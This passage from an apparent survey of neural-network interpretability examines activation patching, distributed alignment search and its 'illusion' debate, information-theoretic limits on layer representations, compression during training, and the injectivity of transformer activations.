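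IIA = (number of swaps where the network gives the output the algorithm predicts) / (number of swaps).

Suppose the candidate algorithm for XOR has the variables u = "a without b" and v = "b without a", and returns 1 if either is 1. We match u to the first hidden unit and try all 16 combinations of base and source, ignoring c. In the difference network, the output agrees with the algorithm's prediction in 15 of the 16, an IIA of 94%. In the counting network, it agrees in only 7, an IIA of 44%, and matching u to the second unit also gives 7. The swaps therefore show that the algorithm describes the difference network and not the counting network.

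This test requires knowing which part of the activation to swap, but a trained network often spreads a variable over many neurons. Geiger and colleagues describe a network trained to determine whether two pairs of objects have the same relation, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. The natural algorithm checks each pair and then compares the results. No grouping of individual neurons in the trained network matched these steps, but directions found by rotating the activation space did.

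Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such a rotation. It multiplies the activation by a matrix R, swaps some of the new coordinates and rotates back:

ĥ = R⁻¹[(I − D)R h(base) + D R h(source)].

D is a diagonal matrix with ones for the coordinates to swap and zeros elsewhere. The network's weights stay fixed while gradient descent adjusts R to make the output after each swap match the algorithm's prediction. Researchers then measure IIA on new pairs of inputs. If the variable takes up a single direction v of length one, the formula reduces to

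ĥ = h(base) + (v·h(source) − v·h(base))v.

In the original method, the researcher has to choose the number of coordinates in advance. Boundless DAS, from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns that number as well.

DAS relies on linear maps because a sufficiently flexible nonlinear map can make almost any algorithm appear to fit the network. Even with a linear map, gradient descent can find any direction that produces the predicted output, including directions that the network does not normally use.

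### Activations that no input produces

The difference network's only failed swap combines h₁ from the input (1, 0) with h₂ from the input (0, 1). This gives the activation (1, 1), which no input produces, and the network outputs 2.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that this is a general problem. Suppose the activations for one class fill a disc of radius r. Combining the first coordinate of one point in the disc with the second coordinate of another can give a point outside the disc, at distance r√2 from the centre. Grant and colleagues measured the same kind of shift for Boundless DAS, sparse-autoencoder reconstructions and patches that add the average difference between two classes.

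Such a shift is often harmless, for instance when later layers ignore the direction of the change. But it can also activate units that are silent on every natural input. Grant and colleagues built a small circuit in which an average-difference patch changes the decision as intended, but for one input the whole score comes from such a unit. Someone who checked only the output would count the patch as a success.

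Adding a penalty to DAS for moving activations too far from natural ones reduced that shift in a 7-billion-parameter language model without lowering IIA. Grant and colleagues caution that a smaller shift makes hidden pathways less likely but does not rule them out.

### The dispute over dormant pathways

Makelov and colleagues had already shown that DAS itself can create this kind of effect. Their smallest example is a network that copies its input x through three hidden units:

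h = (x, 0, x), y = 2h₂ + h₃.

The output gets x from the third unit, h₃. The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second unit is a dormant pathway, since it could affect the output but is always 0 in a normal run. If we run the network on an input of 1 and patch in the value from an input of 5 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, the hidden activation becomes (3, 2, 1) and the output becomes 5. We would expect the same output if this direction carried x to the output, but in a normal run only h₃ does that. The patch works because the first unit differs between the two inputs, and patching along this direction transfers that difference to the second unit.

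Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, using sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and break off after "John gave a bottle of milk to", where the model should answer "Mary". The target variable was the order of the two names. Earlier research had identified the attention heads that pass on this information and had found no significant role for the MLP in layer 8, so they ran DAS on that MLP and compared the result with one from the residual stream after the same layer. They measured the percentage of the model's preference for the correct name that each patch removed. Above 100%, the preference reversed on average.

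| What they patched in layer 8 | Preference removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without the part that the MLP's output weights ignore | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Residual-stream direction found by DAS | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Makelov and colleagues found that a single direction in the MLP had a large effect, while the whole MLP had almost none. Most of that effect disappeared when they removed the part of the direction that the output weights ignore. A dormant pathway would produce this result, which they called an "interpretability illusion". They did not reject DAS altogether, and regard the residual-stream direction as a genuine success.

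Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, rejected the word "illusion", arguing that these effects are facts about how networks distribute information. They also argued that the test for illusions rejects good explanations. When they applied it to h₃ in the copying network and removed the part that the output weights map to zero, the patched output was 1.8 instead of 5.

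That number depends on a detail of the calculation. Wu and colleagues left the remaining vector shorter than length one, whereas Makelov and colleagues define patching along a direction using a vector of length one. With a vector of length one, the output is 5, so h₃ passes. However, (1, 1, 0)/√2 also passes, because the output depends on only one direction, and both candidates point along it once the part that the output weights ignore is removed. The test therefore cannot distinguish them in this network. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction between the two directions is artificial in the toy example, since rotating the hidden layer can swap their roles.

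The two groups also disagreed about what counts as a finding in GPT-2. Wu and colleagues concluded that DAS had found nothing in the MLP because the IIA there was about 4%, compared with around 85% in their work on the language model Alpaca. They noted that a patch could remove half of a very slight preference without changing any answers. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components often contribute to the same answer, so a component that consistently removes half of the model's preference matters even if it cannot change the answer alone.

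A second experiment, on factual recall, has a clearer flaw. Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each DAS direction on the same single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues objected that such a direction may only return the source's answer, and that DAS, like any other learned model, needs many training examples and separate test examples.

### Planting pathways to test the tests

In an ordinary language model, nobody knows which successful patches rely on a dormant pathway. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) therefore added such pathways to four models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The added pathways are inactive on every test prompt, so the models' answers stay the same, but an intervention can activate them. Switching a pathway off shows whether a patch depended on it.

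In one task, the models had to choose "he" or "she" after a phrase such as "The king from Paris said that". When the planted pathway pushed units outside their normal range, DAS relied mainly on that pathway in 81–100% of its successes. In a task about singular and plural verbs, the share ranged from under 10% in GPT-2 to as much as 76% in Qwen2.5-7B. High IIA in these cases was poor evidence about how the models normally choose their answers.

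Checking whether a patched activation looks natural did not solve the problem, because on the pronoun task, successful patches that relied on a planted pathway were often closer to natural activations than genuine successes were. A better test held each neuron in later layers within its range for normal runs with the same answer and measured how much of the model's preference disappeared. For pathways that push units outside their normal range, this test separated the two kinds of success with an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00. In GPT-2, adding to DAS a penalty for unnatural activity in later layers reduced the share of pronoun successes that relied mainly on these pathways from nearly all to under 5%.

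Liu and Chen designed the planted pathways to be exploitable, so results from these pathways do not show how common they are in ordinary models. When Liu and Chen applied the range test to the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successes with standard interventions relied on activity outside the normal range. This fits Wu and colleagues' doubts about how often the problem arises. The main exception was a version of DAS that could not use the direction ordinary DAS had found. In Qwen2.5-7B, 49 of this version's 154 successes on the verb task looked suspicious. Liu and Chen could not confirm that the model had used an abnormal route, because there was no planted pathway to switch off.

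The low rates in unmodified models also depend on what the range test can detect. Liu and Chen planted another kind of pathway that keeps every neuron within its normal range and makes only the combination of values unusual. The range test caught at most 2.6% of the successes that relied on this pathway.

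## How much about its rule must a layer retain?

A probe cannot read a variable that a layer has discarded, and an intervention on that layer cannot change it. Information theory limits what a layer can discard if the network is still to give the right outputs. These limits hold for every possible readout and, unlike usable information, don't depend on how hard the information is to extract.

### What a layer can discard

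Let X be the input, Y the correct output and T₁, T₂, … the activations of successive layers. Each layer computes its activation from the one before, so information about X or Y has to pass through every layer in turn. The data-processing inequality states that it can only stay the same or shrink on the way:

H(X) ≥ I(X;T₁) ≥ I(X;T₂) ≥ …

I(X;Y) ≥ I(T₁;Y) ≥ I(T₂;Y) ≥ …

Anyone who knows T₁ can compute T₂ from it, so T₂ cannot contain any information that T₁ lacks. This limit applies to whole layers, but in a transformer, a single token's vector can gain information from one layer to the next because attention adds information from other tokens.

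A representation T of the input X is sufficient for the output Y if I(T;Y) = I(X;Y), meaning that T keeps all the information X has about Y. It is minimal sufficient if it also keeps as little information about X as possible. For y = a XOR b with three fair input bits, the options include the following.

| What the layer holds | Bits about the input, I(X;T) | Bits about the output, I(T;Y) |
|---|---|---|
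| a, b and c | 3 | 1 |
| a and b | 2 | 1 |
| Hidden layer of the difference network | 1.5 | 1 |
| Hidden layer of the counting network | 1.5 | 1 |
| y | 1 | 1 |
| a | 1 | 0 |

Keeping *a* takes as many bits as keeping *y* but gives no information about *y*. The two hidden layers have the same scores because each has one activation that occurs half the time and two that occur a quarter of the time. But the probing results showed that the layers discard different information, so the number of bits in a layer is not enough to identify which algorithm the network uses.

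The minimal sufficient representation is the answer y itself. A layer that holds only y no longer shows how the network computed it. By the data-processing inequality, no readout of such a layer could distinguish the counting network from the difference network. A search for intermediate variables therefore has to examine layers before the network discards them.

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, point out that mutual information also does not depend on the complexity of a rule. It stays the same if we shuffle which inputs go with which outputs, so we cannot use it to tell a simple rule from a random-looking one. For example, the minimum information a layer must retain is the same for y = a as for y = a XOR b. They propose adding a little noise to the rule, which makes the output less certain for inputs near the boundary between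 two classes. The amount of information then depends on the shape of the boundary.

### The information bottleneck

The information bottleneck, which Tishby and colleagues introduced in 1999, lets a representation give up some information about the output in return for keeping less about the input. It chooses the T that minimises

I(X;T) − β I(T;Y),

where β sets how much a bit about the output is worth. For XOR, this comes to 2 − β for keeping a and b, 1 − β for keeping y, and 0 for keeping nothing. Keeping nothing is best for every β below 1, and keeping y is best for every β above 1.

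*Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* (Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk, 2018) shows that the same thing happens whenever the input determines the output. A representation with r bits about the input has at most r bits about the output, and never more than H(Y). A graph of the maximum I(T;Y) against r therefore rises in a straight line to H(Y) and then stays flat, with its corner at T = Y. Varying β repeatedly selects this corner and never singles out a point on the slope.

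The points on the slope have optimal representations, but these can be trivial. One example outputs y half the time and 0 otherwise. It keeps 0.31 bits about the input, all of which concern y, so no representation that keeps 0.31 bits about the input can hold more information about y. Optimality in this sense is therefore not evidence that a representation reveals anything interesting about the computation.

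Kolchinsky and colleagues also show that the layers of an accurate classifier cannot trade prediction against compression. Every layer has to keep nearly all the information about the output y, so layers can differ only in how much other information they keep. In both XOR networks, the input, hidden layer and output layer hold 3, 1.5 and 1 bits of information about the input, and each holds the full bit about y.

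### Allowing some errors

Rate-distortion theory, which Claude Shannon founded, asks how much information a code needs if some errors are acceptable. The rate is the mutual information between a source X and its reconstruction X̂, and the distortion d(X, X̂) measures the error. The rate-distortion function is the lowest rate that keeps the average distortion at or below D:

R(D) = min I(X;X̂), over all codes with E[d(X, X̂)] ≤ D.

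For a fair bit, with distortion equal to the share of errors, this becomes

R(D) = 1 − h(D) for D up to ½,

where h(D) = −D log₂ D − (1 − D) log₂(1 − D) is the entropy of a bit that is wrong with probability D. Since h(0.11) is about 0.5, accepting an 11% error rate in y reduces the cost from 1 bit to about half a bit. At an error rate of 50% the cost is zero, because guessing requires no information.

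The code that reaches the half-bit limit copies y and flips it at random 11% of the time. An ordinary network has no such randomness and may keep far more information for the same error rate. For example, the rule a OR b disagrees with XOR on a quarter of the inputs. The limit for that error rate is 0.19 bits, but a layer that stores a OR b keeps 0.81 bits about the input.

A hidden layer computes its code from the input, but ordinary training penalises only errors in the output. This is the indirect form of the problem. As Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Learn-to-Compute Paradigms for Rate-Distortion-Type Problems*, explain, it reduces to the standard form with a new distortion, the output error to expect for a given input:

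d̄(x, ŷ) = E[d(Y, ŷ) | X = x].

The choice of distortion measure makes a large difference for XOR. A code that stores a and b separately, each with 11% errors, takes about 1 bit and gets XOR wrong about 20% of the time. Using the same bit to store y gives no errors. Training a network to give correct outputs therefore doesn't favor keeping a good copy of the input, which fits the finding by Spiridonov and colleagues that trained layers usually preserve less of their input than random ones. A natural language autoencoder is also a bottleneck, but its distortion is measured by errors in the activation it rebuilds from a description in words.

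Even for a fixed input and output, the information a layer needs depends on how we measure errors. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (Nikolaou, 2026) gives an example with 19 input bits. Three bits encode a number from 0 to 7, and the other 16 are random. The label is 1 if the number is at least 4 and 0 otherwise, but it is randomly flipped with probability 20% for even numbers and 10% for odd ones. Predicting the more likely label takes only 1 bit, which records whether the number is at least 4. Predicting the probability of each label takes 2 bits, because the layer must also retain whether the number is odd or even. If we measure errors in the probabilities by log loss, the indirect problem is the same as the information bottleneck.

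### When the rule itself is unknown

In these examples we know the rule and ask what a layer keeps about the input. For rule recovery, we also need to know how much the activations reveal about the rule. Let V be the unknown rule, M the number of candidate rules and Z the activations that a researcher has collected. Fano's inequality relates the error rate e of any guess to the uncertainty that remains:

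h(e) + e log₂(M − 1) ≥ H(V | Z).

The left-hand side is the most uncertainty that is compatible with an error rate of e. There are at most h(e) bits of uncertainty about whether the guess is wrong. If it is wrong, there are at most log₂(M − 1) more about which of the other rules is right. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, give a simpler form for equally likely rules. Combined with the data-processing inequality, it is

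e ≥ 1 − (I(V;Z) + 1) / log₂ M.

There are 16 Boolean rules on two bits, so identifying one takes 4 bits if all are equally likely. Suppose the activations reveal only that the output is 0 for (0,0) and 1 for both (0,1) and (1,0). They provide 3 bits of information and leave two candidates, a XOR b and a OR b, so the best guess is wrong half the time. But the simple form of Fano's inequality gives a lower bound of 1 − (3 + 1)/4 = 0 on this error rate, and the full form gives only about 12%.

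The bound is loose because Fano's inequality must hold for every distribution with one bit of uncertainty. Two rules could be equally likely, as here, or one rule could have a probability of 88% while the other 15 share the remaining 12%, in which case the best guess is wrong only 12% of the time. If we apply the inequality to the two remaining rules alone, M is 2 and it becomes h(e) ≥ 1, which gives the correct error rate of 50%.

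With more rules, even the simple form of Fano's inequality can rule out reliable recovery. There are 2¹⁰²⁴ rules on ten bits. If the activations reveal the outputs on half of the 1,024 inputs, the simple form puts the error rate at 49.9% or higher. The true error rate is almost 100%, because the chance of guessing all 512 missing outputs is 1 in 2⁵¹². A low bound from Fano's inequality is therefore not evidence that recovery will succeed.

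Exact recovery is also a strict standard. In the two-bit example, the two remaining rules differ on only one of the four inputs, so guessing either one always succeeds if one wrong output is allowed. Scarlett and Cevher cover a version of the inequality for this kind of approximate recovery.

The training data also limit what a layer can retain. If a network learns about a specified rule only through examples, its activations cannot contain more information about that rule than the examples do. *Supervised Learning as Lossy Compression* (Sugiyama and Uchida, 2026) develops this idea by treating the true rule as the source, the training set as its code and the learning algorithm as the decoder. The number of examples corresponds to the rate, and the error on new inputs to the distortion. The paper derives a minimum number of examples for any given learning algorithm, with separate terms for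 overfitting and for how poorly the algorithm's inductive bias suits the task.

If a network trains only on the three pairs of bits in the example above, its response to (1,1) doesn't show whether its trainers intended XOR or OR.

### Does training make networks compress?

A network that gives correct outputs may still keep a full copy of its input in every layer. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby argued that training tends to remove the parts of the input that the network doesn't need. They trained small networks of tanh units, whose values lie between −1 and 1, on a rule with 12 binary inputs. To estimate the information in a layer, they divided this range into 30 bins and recorded each unit's bin for all 4,096 possible inputs.

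Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported that the layers gained information about the output during a fitting phase of a few hundred passes through the data, then lost information about the input during a much longer compression phase. They attributed the compression to the noise in stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, which estimates each update from a small batch of examples. They believed that this compression was largely responsible for the absence of overfitting in deep learning.

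The main objection is that these networks cannot compress, if compression is measured by exact mutual information. *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (Saxe, Bansal and colleagues, 2019) explains that I(X;T) is generally infinite for continuous inputs in a network without internal noise. With a finite set of inputs, a tanh layer gives each input its own activation for almost any choice of weights. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) points out that I(X;T) is then constant. For 4,096 equally likely inputs, it stays at 12 bits throughout training, so any change in the estimate must come from how the activations are binned.

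Saxe and colleagues showed how this happens with a single tanh unit. When its weight is small, increasing the weight spreads the unit's values over more bins and the estimate rises. When the weight is very large, almost every value is close to −1 or 1, so only two bins are in use and the estimate falls to about 1 bit. A ReLU unit's output has no upper limit, and its estimate keeps rising with the weight. In full networks, the estimates also showed a compression phase with tanh but not with ReLU.

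Other experiments by Saxe and colleagues also went against the theory. Compression was similar when they computed each update from the whole training set, so the noise from small batches was not the main cause. Some networks did well on new inputs without compressing, and others compressed without doing well. They also described a family of linear networks that compute exactly the same mapping but have different amounts of information about the input once noise is added. The mapping alone therefore does not determine the measured information.

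But they did find a form of compression that makes sense for learning a rule. When some parts of the input were irrelevant to the task, the hidden layer lost information about those parts while the network was fitting the data, not in a later phase. The layer's total information about the input could still increase. Spiridonov and colleagues mention later work by Gabrié and colleagues that found compression in tasks of this kind even with ReLU.

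Goldfeld and colleagues made mutual information meaningful by adding a small amount of random noise to every hidden unit during training and use. The noise did little harm to accuracy, as a network for handwritten digits made about 50 errors without it and 51 with noise of standard deviation 0.1. The researchers found that compression sometimes occurs in noisy networks because training clusters the activations for inputs of the same class, and the noise then makes them harder to tell apart. The binned estimates in the earlier studies had measured this same clustering.

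Their results are also evidence against a simple link between compression and learning a rule well. A noisy tanh network that compressed reached 97% accuracy on test data, but its test loss began to rise late in training while compression continued. A version with constrained weights showed almost no compression and reached 98%.

Clustering can hide variables from a coarse or noisy readout. Suppose a tanh layer gives (0,1) and (1,0) activations that differ only in the sixth decimal place. A precise enough readout can still distinguish the two inputs, but if the activations are rounded to three places, only the XOR can be recovered.

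### Measuring information where it is finite

Another way to keep mutual information finite, without adding noise or bins, is to study networks whose units can only be 0 or 1. Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, trained 375 such networks on four datasets and measured I(X;T), which in a deterministic network equals the entropy of the activations.

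Even here the estimates need a lot of data. A layer of d binary units has 2^d possible activations. If there are many more possible activations than test inputs, nearly every input produces a different one, and the estimate is close to log₂ N for N inputs, whatever the true value is. Nothnagel and Geiger calculated that 10,000 inputs are enough for about ten units. An earlier study used at most 60,000 images for layers of 20 units, which have about a million possible activations.

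Compression was common in layers small enough to measure, and in most experiments the information about the input fell by at least 25% from its peak. The last hidden layer of one network for handwritten digits ended with little more than 3.3 bits (log₂ 10), which suggests that its activations had mostly collapsed to ten patterns, one for each digit. Such a layer is close to minimal sufficient, and would show which digit the network recognised but little about how.

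Compression did not reliably go with better accuracy. In 12 of Nothnagel and Geiger's 19 comparisons across datasets, architectures and layers, retaining more information about the input was associated with significantly higher accuracy, although two of the 12 involved layers too wide for reliable estimates. The relationship was reversed in four comparisons and not significant in three. The researchers suggest that I(X;T), the information a layer retains about the input, can fall either because the layer discards irrelevant detail or because it fails to learn the task.

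Results from noisy networks are also mixed. *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression* (2023) reduced inputs and activations to four dimensions before estimating information. It found no clear large-scale compression phase, and the number of fitting and compression phases seemed to differ between layers.

### Language models as lossy compression

Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, revived the two-phase account for language models. They studied versions of OLMo2 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, saved at different points in training. They used the current token, or a short run of tokens ending with it, as the input variable and the tokens that follow as the output variable. Information about both rose at first, but information about the input began to fall around the time the model's prediction loss levelled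 off. A model with 32 billion parameters followed the same pattern, but one with 1 billion did not compress and moved slowly away from the bottleneck limit.

Across 47 open models, average performance on six benchmarks correlated with the ratio of output information to input information (r = 0.52), but not with output information alone (r = 0.08). Most of the information that Conklin and colleagues could measure concerned the current token and the few before it. A rule that depends on distant parts of a prompt might therefore account for only a small share of the information in a layer.

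The estimation method limits what these results can show. Conklin and colleagues scale every activation to length one, measure how close it is to a set of random reference directions, and compute the entropy of the resulting distribution. This is a smoother version of binning. They say their estimates are useful for comparing models on the same data but may not match the true entropy. They also measure distance from the line where input and output information are equal, which is a looser limit than the true information bottleneck.

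The objection from Goldfeld and colleagues applies here too. If a transformer gives every distinct text a distinct activation, which the next section examines, its exact information about the current token cannot fall during training. The measured compression would then reflect activations moving closer together in direction. That may well affect what the model does and what a probe can easily read, but it does not show that the model has discarded the information.

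### Stored and expressed information

A trained model can also retain a lot of information that has almost no effect on the rule it follows. Nikolaou studies interpolating models, which fit every training label perfectly, including the wrong ones. With 4,096 training examples from the 19-bit task above, any such model, good or bad, must store the same amount of label noise, about 2,437 bits, because anyone with the model and the training inputs can recover every label.

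What differs is how much of this information reaches predictions on new inputs. Nikolaou calls this expressed information and defines it at an input x as

V(x) = H(prediction at x),

where the entropy is over models trained afresh on different random samples. If every retrained model gives the same prediction, V(x) is zero and the noise in any particular sample makes no difference at x.

Two models in the study store the same amount of noise but express different amounts of it. The first keeps a table of its training examples and returns the stored label when the input is in the table. For any other input, it takes a majority vote among training examples with the same number from 0 to 7. It expresses 0.007 bits on average, and its error rate is 0.1 percentage points above the best possible rate of 15%. The second model copies the label of the most similar training example. It expresses 0.642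 bits, and its error rate is 12.5 points above the best possible.

Low expressed information does not by itself show that a model has learned the right rule, since a model that makes the same mistake after every retraining also expresses no information. V depends on how predictions vary across training samples, so it cannot be computed from one trained model's activations. A readout that recovered everything the majority-vote model stores would return thousands of bits of label noise, but the rule the model applies to nearly all new inputs needs only one output for each of eight numbers.

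## What happens when different inputs or different rules share one code?

When several inputs produce the same activation, a researcher cannot tell from the activation which one the network received. However, the way a layer groups inputs is evidence about the rule. Several rules can also give the same outputs on every input a researcher has tried, in which case those outputs do not show which rule the network follows.

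### Inputs that share an activation

Suppose a layer in a network for y = a XOR b holds only y. It sorts the eight inputs into two groups of four, and later layers must give every input in a group the same output. They can therefore compute only 2² = 4 of the 256 possible mappings: XOR, its opposite, and the two constant mappings. Observing one output from each group then identifies XOR.

A layer with k distinct activations leaves 2ᵏ possible mappings. The hidden layers of the difference network and the counting network each have three, so each leaves eight mappings. If a layer gives each of the eight inputs a different activation, its grouping of inputs doesn't rule out any of the 256 mappings.

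This reasoning works only for someone who can see which input produced which activation. Without the inputs, we learn only that a layer holding y takes two values equally often. Seventy mappings, including y = a, output 1 on exactly half of the inputs, and they would all look the same.

Larger networks rarely sort inputs this neatly, so it helps to measure how much they merge. Conklin (2025), in *Information Structure in Mappings*, calls many-to-one structure entanglement. The measure starts by giving each input a label l and looking at the distribution of codes Z for each label. It then mixes these distributions in proportion to how common the labels are, M = Σ P(l) P(Z | l), and computes

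D = H(M) − Σ P(l) H(Z | l).

This is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It is zero when every label has the same distribution of codes, and largest when no two labels share a code. With n equally likely labels, dividing by log₂ n puts it between 0 and 1. The table gives its values for the two XOR networks.

| Inputs (a, b) compared | Difference network | Counting network |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.75 | 0.75 |
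| (0,1) and (1,0) | 1 | 0 |
| (0,0) and (1,1) | 0 | 1 |

Both hidden layers keep 1.5 of the 2 bits, so the first row cannot distinguish the networks. The other rows show which inputs each network merges, but only because we chose the right inputs to compare. Conklin also describes the reverse structure, called variation, in which one label gets different codes in different contexts. Adding the unused unit h₃ = c to the difference network creates variation, because each pair (a, b) now has two activations, but D stays the same.

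Training can directly push different inputs towards the same code. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (Samuelson, 2026) describes a company's privacy system that reduces a 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit to two numbers. Training pulls the codes for images of the same digit towards a common centre. A linear classifier correctly identified 98.6% of test images from the two numbers, compared with 92.4% from the pixels. Samuelson argues that nobody can reconstruct an image from its code. But two 32-bit numbers can together take 2⁶⁴ values, so images of the same digit may have codes that are close but not equal.

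### Do language models merge prompts?

A mapping that never gives two inputs the same code is called injective. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that decoder-only transformers, the standard design for language models, almost surely have this property. Different prompts give different activations at the last token. The proof assumes:

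- a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length;
- components that are real-analytic, which roughly means that a power series describes them near every point;
- random initial weights from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian;
- a finite number of gradient descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1.

"Almost surely" means with probability one over the random initial weights.

A single unit shows why the second assumption matters. The unit tanh(w₁a − w₂b) gives (0,0) and (1,1) the same value only if w₁ = w₂. On a graph of w₁ against w₂, these weights form a line, which has no area, so random weights have zero probability of landing on it. The unit ReLU(w₁a − w₂b) gives both inputs the value 0 whenever w₂ is at least w₁, which covers half the graph. Unlike tanh, ReLU is not real-analytic, because it has a corner at zero, so the theorem does not apply to ReLU networks. The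 difference network can still merge (0,0) and (1,1) after its weights change slightly.

The proof for a whole transformer follows the same idea. For two prompts s and s′, let r be the last-token activation and θ the weights, and define

g(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖².

The prompts collide when g(θ) = 0. Since g is real-analytic, it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set with no volume. One choice of weights that separates the prompts is enough to rule out the first case. If the prompts have different last tokens or different lengths, we can make the last activation depend only on the last token and its position. If they first differ earlier, we can set an attention head to copy the token at that position to the end. There are finitely many pairs of prompts, so the set of weights that make any pair collide also has no volume.

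Training keeps the probability of a collision at zero after any finite number of steps. A gradient descent step replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the training loss and η the step size. This map can stretch or bend the space of weights, but Nikolaou and colleagues show that it cannot squash a region with positive volume into a set with none. A step therefore cannot raise the probability of landing on weights that cause collisions above zero.

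Someone can still cause a collision deliberately, for instance by giving two tokens the same embedding vector. Quantisation, which rounds weights to a small set of values, also breaks the assumptions.

Nikolaou and colleagues looked for collisions in practice using 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, other text collections and Python code. They compared the last-token activations of all 5 billion pairs, counting a distance below 10⁻⁶ as a collision, and found none in any model. The closest pair in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 apart at the first layer and 0.620 apart at the last. They then took the ten prompts with the closest activations and added every possible next token to each, producing more than 343 billion pairs per model. They found no collisions among these in GPT-2 Small or Gemma 3 1B. They also found none in quantised models.

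They also built an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers a prompt from the activations of one layer. It needs the model's weights and the activation at every token position. Since each activation depends only on the tokens up to that point, SIPIT can work from left to right:

1. Try tokens in the first position until one reproduces the recorded activation.
2. Keep that token and repeat the search at the next position.
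3. Continue to the end of the prompt.

SIPIT needs at most T × V trials to recover a prompt of T tokens from a vocabulary of V tokens. It uses gradients to choose which tokens to try first. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from GPT-2 Small's activations in an average of 28 seconds per prompt, compared with 3,890 seconds when it tried tokens in random order.

The theorem implies that the last activation alone determines the whole prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient algorithm for recovering the prompt from it to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) explains that injectivity guarantees one correct answer but does not make it easy to compute.

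### When two codes are close enough to count as one

Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails on one of these models, missing information is not the reason. This is true of exact activations, but real ones have limited precision. The last-token activation in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 entries, so at 16 bits each it can take at most 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ values. With a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, each token adds about 17 bits. There are therefore more 4,000-token prompts than possible activations, so some of those prompts must share an activation, even if nobody ever finds such a pair.

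Noise makes codes indistinguishable much sooner. SIPIT is guaranteed to work if the error in each activation is less than half the distance between the two closest candidates. For the closest pair of prompts in Llama's first layer, an error of just over 0.0005 could be enough to confuse them. At the last layer, it would take about 0.31. Whether two prompts share a code therefore depends on how precisely the activations are read, which is why the compression that Conklin and colleagues measured in OLMo2 is compatible with injectivity.

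Injectivity also gives no evidence that a model has learned a rule, because the theorem covers transformers with random weights. If every prompt has its own activation, grouping prompts by identical activations doesn't rule out any mapping from prompts to outputs. The groups that matter for the rule are sets of prompts whose activations later layers treat alike. To find them, a researcher can swap the activations of two prompts and check whether the output changes.

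### Rules that agree on every input seen

Now suppose that c always equals a XOR b in the data. Only the inputs (0,0,0), (0,1,1), (1,0,1) and (1,1,0) appear, and on these the rules "compute a XOR b" and "copy c" give the same outputs. They give different outputs on the other four inputs. A network with perfect accuracy on the data could implement either rule, or any of the other 14 mappings that fit.

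Activations can narrow this down. If every hidden layer gives (0,1,1) and (1,0,1) the same activation, the network may be copying c. If some layer gives them different activations, it holds more than c. But it need not use the extra information. Consider the difference network with the additional unit h₃ = c and the output

y = α(h₁ + h₂) + (1 − α)h₃.

The network computes XOR when α = 1 and copies c when α = 0. Every value of α gives the same activations and outputs on the four inputs in the data, so no readout of those activations could identify the rule.

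A new input can distinguish XOR from copying c. On (0,0,1), the network outputs 1 − α, which is 0 for XOR and 1 for copying c. An intervention can also distinguish them, without a new input. If we run the network on (0,0,0) but set h₃ to its value on (0,1,1), the hidden activation becomes (0, 0, 1), which is what the missing input would produce. Either test is enough to choose between these two rules, but choosing among all 16 mappings that fit the data requires the outputs for all four missing inputs.

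In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) tested how much internal evidence helps in trained transformers. They trained 270 small models to classify strings of brackets. Each training string either had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and was properly nested, or had neither property, so a model could succeed by counting or by checking the nesting. To find out which rule each model had learned, the researchers used strings such as "())(", which has equal numbers but is not properly nested.

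All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on ordinary validation data, but on the new strings some followed the counting rule and others the nesting rule. A few one-layer models classified the new strings by their first bracket alone, although that rule fails on half of the negative examples in the training data. The models must have suppressed this rule on familiar strings, so tests on those strings alone would not have revealed it.

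Li and colleagues then looked for signs of the rule in the models' attention patterns on familiar strings. In some models, an attention head distinguished positions where the string so far had more closing brackets than opening ones from all other positions. Models with such a head usually followed the nesting rule on the new strings. The researchers found a similar link in 79 models that turned English statements into questions, where the model could move either the first auxiliary verb or the main one.

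These heads did not always help the model follow the rule they predicted. When the researchers replaced all attention in the bracket models with uniform attention, models with one type of head followed the nesting rule less often. Models with another type followed it more often, so that type of attention had been making them follow the rule less. The change had large effects on new strings but reduced accuracy on familiar ones by only 0.6 percentage points on average, so a test on familiar strings would have missed most of what attention was doing.

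Li and colleagues argue that predicting behaviour on new inputs is worthwhile even when the evidence is only correlational. But they found the correlation by training many models and testing them on inputs for which the rules give different outputs. Someone studying a single large language model has no such set of models to compare it with.

### Reporting the truth or predicting what people believe

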